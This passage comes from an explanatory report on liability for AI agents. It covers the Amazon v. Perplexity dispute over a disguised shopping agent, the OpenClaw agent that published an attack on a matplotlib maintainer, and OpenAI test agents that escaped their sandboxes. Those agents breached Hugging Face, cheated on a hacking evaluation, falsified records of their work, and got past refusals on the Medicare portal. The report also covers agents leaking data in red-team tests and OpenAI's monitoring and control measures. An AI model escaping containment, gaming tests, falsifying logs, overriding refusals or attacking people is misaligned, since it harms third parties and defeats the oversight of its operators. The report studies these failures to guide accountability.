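At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest reported ruling, covered on 1 December, a judge trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). In May, Chesney had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*). No court has yet decided, on the full evidence, whether Perplexity broke the law.

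### Whether an agent inherits its user's right to enter

People already expect their tools to have the same access they do. Someone who shops with a screen reader, or with a browser that fills in forms, doesn't ask each shop for permission. On this view, Comet's agent does only what the customer could do by hand, and Perplexity argues that any intent the agent has should count as the customer's.

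Judge Eric Tung, another member of the panel, suggested at the June hearing that the user could instead be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. If the key analogy fits, it matters who issued the key and on what terms, because a customer can't pass on more access than Amazon granted.

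This weakens the inheritance argument even for those who accept that an agent inherits the customer's right to enter, because the agent should also inherit the conditions attached to that right, and Amazon's conditions keep agents out of accounts. Amazon relied on these conditions directly in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reported that Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

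Under that approach, the customer is the one who breaks the agreement. But someone who asks Comet for a phone charger has no reason to know which user-agent string the browser sends. Perplexity chose the string, and Amazon had objected before the product was public. The customer granted access to the account, but Perplexity could foresee the conflict and could have ended it by changing its software. The duty to disclose the agent therefore belongs mainly to Perplexity, whatever the courts decide about hacking.

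A site's consent shouldn't settle everything either, because a shop can set any condition it likes, including one that shuts out every agent except its own. That is a good reason for courts or legislators to limit what large shops may refuse, but it doesn't justify letting each agent maker decide which refusals to ignore. A disguise that gets an agent into a shop's site would also get it into the site of a bank or clinic that had sound reasons for keeping it out.

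### The platforms' case

Amazon argues that an outside agent brings risks into its store that it can't control. Search Engine Journal reported that in August 2025 Brave, a rival browser maker, described a prompt injection flaw in Comet that let attackers reach data in a user's other open tabs. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that Amazon also objected that Perplexity sent private account information to Perplexity's own servers.

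A shop may also look for machine-like behaviour to spot stolen accounts, and that signal is less useful if honest customers' agents behave the same way without identifying themselves.

Amazon also cites its relationship with customers, in which it says it has invested billions of dollars. In its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says that Comet may miss the best price or delivery method and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

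### The agent makers' case

Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying" and argues that internet users have the right to pick any AI they want, including the software they shop with. The appeals court gave this argument some weight, finding that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

The argument is also about competition. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it shows shoppers advertising that an agent can ignore. Perplexity said in a statement that agents "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). If shops can refuse every outside agent, a new company can't compete with the shops' own agents, however good its product is.

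Perplexity also warned in its appeal brief that platforms could use criminal statutes to block rival technology that their users choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Civil liberties groups argued in their own brief that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites, according to Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

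### Where both arguments fall short

Amazon's evidence did not fully support its security argument. Its own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, according to Perplexity, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon's. The appeals court found the damage to the shopping experience more abstract than the harms in earlier cases. It was also unsure how much customers would blame the agent for that damage, since they had chosen to use it.

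Perplexity's case for choice and competition doesn't justify making its agent hard to recognise, because customers can choose an agent that identifies itself. But Amazon would block such an agent, and its maker would lose customers to makers of disguised ones. A rule that requires agents to identify themselves will work better if it also limits when a site may turn them away.

### Two bills in Congress

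Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI AGENT Act* on 21 July 2026. According to his office's summary, the bill would require certain large online platforms to give agents secure access. Agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and would have to show websites that they have valid authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would keep a registry of trusted agents.

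According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill, S. 5051, would let users delegate their access to an agent on the same terms they have themselves. A platform could not favour its own agents, but it could set security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access. It would have to report refusals to the FTC, and the agent's provider could seek a review. Agent providers would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and not use customers' data for advertising. Users could not waive these duties.

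The bill would create a separate means of access for registered agents. It doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, so it would not make Comet's present method lawful. Perplexity would gain access to large platforms, but only if it stopped disguising its agent. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes a mistake, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

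Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover checks on what agents do, tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of an organisation's agents. Gottheimer wants companies to be able to identify the agents on their networks and know who is behind them.

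This bill would make agents easier to recognise but would not give them a right to enter websites. Its standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year after the bill becomes law to write the standards. Axios noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

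### What a deployer should do meanwhile

A deployer should give its agent a user-agent string that names it and should publish a contact for complaints. Anyone can copy a string, so the deployer should also sign the agent's requests cryptographically, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent. The deployer shouldn't alter the string after a site blocks the agent, because a court could treat the change as evidence of deliberate evasion.

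The deployer should also keep a list of sites that have refused the agent and enforce it in software outside the model. If a customer asks for a listed site, the agent can explain the refusal and let the customer shop there by hand. Muse's users learned of Amazon's refusal from a popup when they tried to shop. Honouring refusals deprives customers of a useful feature and may help a dominant shop. But the Ninth Circuit distinguished the Power Ventures ruling without overturning it, so a company that continues after a written refusal still takes a legal risk. A deployer that considers a refusal unfair can challenge it in court while keeping its agent off the site.

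For many shopping tasks, the agent can compare products on public pages without an account, and the customer can then sign in and pay. Where a site allows agents into accounts, the deployer should keep passwords away from the model and tell users where it stores them. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords and draws on secure storage. Both statements could be true, because a system can store a password without passing it to its model.

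Screenshots of an account may show addresses and past orders, so the deployer should collect only what the task needs and delete that data afterwards. It should also label data by the site it came from, so that it can find the data if a court orders it destroyed. Chesney's order would have required Perplexity to destroy everything its agents had taken from Amazon.

Privacy settings need testing too. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two Californians allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that no court has ruled on the claims, which don't come from an independent technical investigation. A deployer can test each setting before release by switching it off and recording what the browser still sends.

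## OpenClaw and the matplotlib incident: agents run by individuals

Amazon knew who had built Comet, so it could write to Perplexity's chief executive and then sue. Someone harmed by an agent that a private individual runs may not know whom to contact. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run their own agents, published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer who had refused its code, and for six days nobody knew whose agent it was.

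### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anyone can copy, run and change it. Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot, according to *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, Xataka's Spanish-language retrospective on its first year. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and talks to it through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

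*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program on the owner's machine connects the model to messages, files and a command line. On a personal computer, the agent can by default access every local file, saved credential and service. Its personality, instructions and memories are stored in text files that the program adds to the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files.

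OpenClaw can also act without a message from its owner. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the owner gets no message. The owner or the agent can schedule jobs for set times, such as a news briefing at seven each morning.

Permission given at setup therefore covers less and less of what the agent does. At 48 heartbeats a day, the agent takes more than 1,000 turns in three weeks. The owner agreed on the first day to connect an email account. By the third week, the agent may be answering a stranger whose message the owner has never seen, under instructions the agent has since rewritten. An approval prompt in Claude Code at least concerns a particular command that is about to run. Heartbeats also work against the periodic renewal of permission that Shavit and colleagues proposed,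 because they restart the agent whether or not anyone is there.

Many agents do much less than this design allows. The six agents that Shapira and colleagues ran rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals on their own. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently, and bugs often stopped scheduled tasks from running. If an agent works unattended for days, its owner probably put some effort into setting that up.

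### The refused contribution

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described the incident in a series of posts that begins with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a pull request, a proposed code change, meant to make the library slightly faster.

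Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib requires a person who understands any new code to take responsibility for it, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Describing the task had taken him longer than writing the code himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

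The agent responded on GitHub with a link to a post on its own website, as Willison (2026) also recorded at the time. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of being prejudiced, insecure and afraid that AI would replace him. The agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It presented invented details as facts. It later posted an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

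### Who ran the agent, and what they had told it

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog often about its work. They had also told it to schedule its own reminders to check for replies. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

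The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but in context "did" looks like a slip for "did not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and to champion free speech. It prohibited being abusive or leaking private information, but everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh found the file strikingly ordinary, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

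The operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, a precaution that developers often recommend. This protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh, since the agent needed only a GitHub account and a website to harm him. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

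Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction is the activity record he compiled, which shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours into that stretch. The record is good evidence of automation, but it can't rule out a short private message from the operator, and no outsider has seen the agent's own logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical, referring to an "alleged AI agent" and noting that people had posed as AIs on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

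The operator deserves more blame if they ordered the attack than if they failed to read it, but they had the duty to prevent it either way. They gave the agent the means to publish, a combative personality and an instruction not to ask. Nobody could have predicted this particular post, but a public quarrel of some kind was easy to foresee. The operator could also have deleted the post or stopped the agent on any of the six days that followed. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a legal paper that proposes a "reasonable agent" standard of care, notes that the operator authorised the goal and the means of communication, but that the agent published without confirmation.

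Shambaugh could repair little of the damage himself. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post instead of his. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that it had to withdraw because an AI had made up quotations from him. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He found clues to where the operator lived but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

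As he noted, whoever deploys an agent like this is responsible in theory, but in practice an outsider can't find out whose computer it runs on. Rules that require agents to identify themselves would help only if hobbyists followed them.

### What open-source projects' rules cover

Matplotlib already had a rule against contributions from autonomous agents. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six open-source organisations, including matplotlib. Only one other policy, from LLVM, which makes tools for building software, covers agents that contribute without a person approving each contribution. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible and assume that the contributor is human.

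They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and the workload of maintainers.

| Organisation | Covers an agent acting alone? | Main features of its policy | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Yes | A person must review the code and be able to answer questions about it | 20 |
| matplotlib | Yes | Bans autonomous agents, with offenders banned and reported to GitHub | 18 |
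| OpenInfra | No | Requires labels on code that AI wrote or helped to write | 18 |
| SymPy | No | Contributors must understand the code they submit | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | No | Guidance on licensing, with voluntary labels | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | No | Guidance on licensing | 7 |

The totals don't show whether an organisation's rules cover a contributor like MJ Rathbun, which matters most here. OpenInfra ties with matplotlib because it has thorough rules on labels and licensing, but they don't cover such a contributor. The totals are also the two researchers' own judgements, and a low one may mean only that an organisation set out to solve a narrower problem. Apache, for example, was mainly concerned with who owns the copyright.

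SymPy, an algebra library, is a practical example of the gap. The same agent submitted code there during the same week, and project members recognised the account. One wrote on the mailing list that in such a case "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment to close the gap, so he was not a neutral observer. SymPy had not adopted the amendment by 7 May 2026.

Even a strong policy lets a project control only what enters its software, not what an agent publishes elsewhere. Matplotlib's rule entitled Shambaugh to refuse the code, and the refusal led to the attack. Banning an account also does little to stop an operator who can open another.

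LLVM's approach depends less on identity, because anyone who can't explain a change fails the test. However, a maintainer reading typed answers can't be sure that a person wrote them. Both approaches take up volunteers' time. Manita and Amari point out that AI has made contributions easier to produce but not easier to review carefully. In February, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their scheme for rewarding reports of security flaws because they couldn't keep up with poor AI-generated reports.

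### Six agents and twenty testers

The matplotlib case is one incident with an anonymous witness. *Agents of Chaos* offers better records because the researchers owned the agents and kept the conversations. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the open model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools and let them run any command. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

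In one test, Shapira told an agent called Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. She was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, and after she pressed it and confirmed twice, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email program by hand.

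Other agents gave away information. When a researcher with no authority over the account claimed to be short of time, one agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details, all invented for the test. The two Claude agents also listed and transferred files for people other than their owner.

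The study's 11 main cases include agents stuck in costly loops, agents deceived by someone impersonating the owner, and one agent passing unsafe habits to another. The researchers also report failed attacks. For example, agents refused to help forge emails, and one refused to tamper with data.

These cases show that the failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for single counterexamples rather than measuring rates. They also granted more access than a careful owner would and tested an early version of OpenClaw. On the other hand, the testers had only two weeks, while an agent with a public email address is exposed to strangers for as long as it runs.

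Shapira and colleagues ask whether the blame for a leaked email belongs to the person who requested it or to whoever created the agent without enough safeguards, but they don't settle who is responsible. They also note that the owner and the model provider shape how the agent behaves. The framework's developers shape it too, because they decide what the agent can do by default.

The owner, the framework's developers and the model's provider all had some part in the leak of the 124 emails. The owner had connected a mailbox to an agent that strangers could message. The framework didn't stop the agent from using the owner's access on a stranger's behalf. The model complied when the stranger claimed the request was urgent, and its provider could have trained it to resist such claims. The person who lied to the agent is the most to blame, but outside a laboratory that person may be impossible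 to find, which would leave the other three to dispute who is responsible for the damage.

### What the author of free software owes

Someone who runs an agent at home has no security team and may never change a setting, so the framework's defaults matter more than they would for a company. Xataka reports that as many as 42,000 OpenClaw installations were at one point exposed to the internet, and that a flaw let an attacker take over a personal installation with one click.

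Some commercial agents have stricter defaults. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which checks a customer's accounts every few hours, needs approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes files, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even with approval. Anthropic can enforce these limits because Duet runs on a virtual machine and not on the customer's own computer. OpenClaw's developers can set only the defaults, because an owner can remove any limit from the code.

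Safer default settings would still help. The software could hold anything the agent writes for the public until the owner has read it, apply the agent's changes to its own instructions only after the owner approves them, and let the agent's access expire unless the owner renews it. MJ Rathbun's operator, who didn't want to be asked for approval, might have switched all of this off. But they would then have deliberately chosen to let the agent publish without review, and it would be harder to call the result an accident.

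OpenClaw has moved in this direction, at least on paper. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security among the parts that changed in September. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has pages on the trust boundary, secrets and writing policies as code. But owners have to read and apply these pages, whereas a default works for people who never open them.

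Warnings are the easiest measure to add and the weakest. They reach only the person who installs the software, and Shambaugh never installed it. Limits on dangerous functions would protect people like him better, but each limit removes something that some owners rely on. Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido whom Shambaugh quotes, goes further and argues that OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous, and that making it safe amounts to rebuilding ChatGPT. This is overstated, since an agent could keep its access to the command line and still need permission to post in public.

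The strongest objection to any legal duty is that it would end open development. Volunteers earn nothing from their code and have no insurance against what strangers do with it. Once they publish it, they can't see the running copies or switch them off. If one reckless owner could get them sued, sensible people would stop publishing or publish anonymously, which would make the software harder to trace and repair. Agents would then come only from large companies, and the public would lose code it can inspect.

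This is a good argument against making volunteers pay for every harm, but a weaker one against expecting reasonable defaults from them. Choosing a safe default takes an author some work once, while liability for unknown users has no obvious limit. Open-source projects already accept duties of this kind without a court order, such as fixing serious security flaws reported to them.

The objection is also weaker the more ongoing control a project has. OpenClaw has a store for "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. An audit by the security firm Koi found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, about one in eight. The project can't recall copies of its program from users' laptops, but it can check the skills in its store and remove the malicious ones. It has since started using the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to help.

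OpenClaw also involves companies and paid professionals. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and an independent foundation took over the project. Xiaomi and LG have built products on OpenClaw. They choose the settings their customers receive and can pay for testing, so a legislator could place the deployer's duties on them rather than on the volunteers who write the shared code. That would protect those companies' customers, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him ran on a free copy operated by someone he couldn't identify.

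## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: the laboratory as deployer

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Like Shambaugh, Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal test. Another OpenAI test agent had entered a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September.

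In both incidents OpenAI trained the model, deployed the agent and set its task. No customer was involved who might have misused the product or approved a bad request, so OpenAI can't share the blame with a customer. This makes the deployer's duties to third parties easier to see. It has to isolate its agents, monitor them, stop them when they go wrong, and tell the people they affect.

### What the agents did

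OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got past these restrictions, began exchanging messages and reached outside systems. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

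OpenAI reported in its technical account of the incident that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

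Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. An approval step doesn't work as a safeguard if other agents can give the approval, so a deployer should accept approvals only through a channel that agents can't write to.

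On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the Medicare agent was doing a much more ordinary job, researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals. It saw aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

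Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, described the impact as relatively minor. The incident is still worrying because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. The agents at Hugging Face came from a hacking test, which might partly explain their behaviour, but a research assistant should treat a refusal as final.

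### Isolating the agents

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It switched off the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that restrain its commercial agents, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a sound reason, since testing with safeguards on would understate what the models could do without them. But it left the sandboxes as almost the only thing containing the agents, and they were less separate than they appeared because they relied on shared supporting services.

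OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. This is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for most companies, because it was testing how well its models could exploit software and should have expected them to try to exploit the software around them too.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With that many, even rare behaviour was likely to occur. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever try to start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). METR traced the main board to a single agent, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it.

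After the incident, OpenAI at first cut off all outbound network access from these research environments. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so the second should hold if the first fails. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in the barriers.

Restoring ordinary safeguards would also help. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But that may not be enough at this scale. If 200 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, two would still do so after a hundredfold reduction.

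This network isolation would not have suited the Medicare agent, which needed the internet for its research. A list of permitted websites might not have stopped it, because researchers routinely use that portal and OpenAI could reasonably have included it. A software block on sites that refuse an agent, like the one for shopping agents, would suit this case better if it took effect at the first refusal and lasted until a person had looked at what happened. This would sometimes halt an agent over a harmless error, but it would inconvenience the deployer instead of the site's owner.

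### Monitoring them

Before July, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and flags signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI could have monitored those evaluations and still measured the model's full abilities, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not restrict the agent. A classifier that blocks actions would distort the measurement.

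OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since the agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a deployer should log an agent's actions from outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change the log.

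The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack without help and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. On 17 July, still unaware that its own agents had caused the breach, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected.

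OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review was costing more than $500,000 a day and covered about 50 petabytes of data. Few deployers could afford a review on that scale, which is a good reason to check agents' actions as they happen.

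OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for every use of tools by models of GPT-6 Astra's class. OpenAI also checks customers' agents for actions that depart from the user's instructions. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide to that service, warns that the monitor can miss problems and doesn't replace human approval.

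### Stopping them

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff allowed the run to continue.

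On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked that service offline. Responders then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it out of use, closed the weaknesses they knew about and built a replacement. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. But its own responders had identified a board on 27 June, and the company did not get that information to the people who decided to restart.

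The decision in June is easier to understand. An agent being tested on hacking will set off alarms meant for hackers, so staff had an innocent explanation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company assumed the activity was part of the evaluation. A written limit on which machines the agent could attack would have helped, because an attack on any other machine would then have counted as an incident, even during a hacking test.

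On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it. OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is building tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI aims to send a notice within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, so an agent might run for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. A fast response can limit an attack that takes days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but it can't make up for weak isolation.

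Stopping an agent also requires knowing where every copy is running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another version in use.

OpenAI's pauses went beyond the affected models. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 20 September, after the new rules were in place, an agent escaped its restrictions during a training session. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most advanced models. Infobae reports that, according to the attorney general, this pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October.

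Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is correct, OpenAI gave up sales because of the kind of behaviour that had caused the earlier incidents, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a short training pause. In November, Antipov mentioned reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also late, though OpenAI had not confirmed that the incidents were the reason.

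### Telling the people affected

The two incidents differ most in how long OpenAI took to warn the owners of the systems.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Owner discovered it | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | 10 September |
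| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from break-in to notice | 9 days | 12 weeks |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, it waited about four weeks after recording the breach internally before emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The message arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody read it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The portal had stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about the flaw, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it.

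The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. An official at Services Australia also wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The victim's own agency was therefore responsible for some of the delay in informing the public.

At the October hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, and said the company had learned that it is better to give partial information. Wanting more facts justifies an investigation, but not silence during it. Services Australia needed only the date, the site's address and a person to call in order to check its own logs and take the portal offline. Early notices will sometimes be mistaken, and they create some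 work for the recipient, but the recipient is better placed than the deployer to decide whether that work is worthwhile.

Another weak point is that the deployer decides what is worth reporting. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and OpenAI said nothing in public until researchers and Reuters exposed it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. That might be a fair reason to leave a case out of a research paper, but it does not help the people who run the wiki.

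Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had traced agents' activity to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Owners like that teacher have no security team to investigate strange edits, so they depend far more than Hugging Face did on the deployer to notify them.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's attorney general counts at least 80 losses of control during internal tests and says OpenAI had made 27 of them public. The two totals are not directly comparable, since one incident can affect several organisations.

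OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. An Australian ministerial aide noted in September that it had promised to publish them within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI decides how to classify each incident, so it still largely controls the timing. A legal deadline would be harder to extend. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to regulators, and two days for the most severe. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

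### Other laboratories, and tests that outsiders run

Agents from other laboratories have also reached real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The evidence for this is thin, because the article is a Ukrainian news story about Medicare that mentions the incident briefly and doesn't explain what went wrong.

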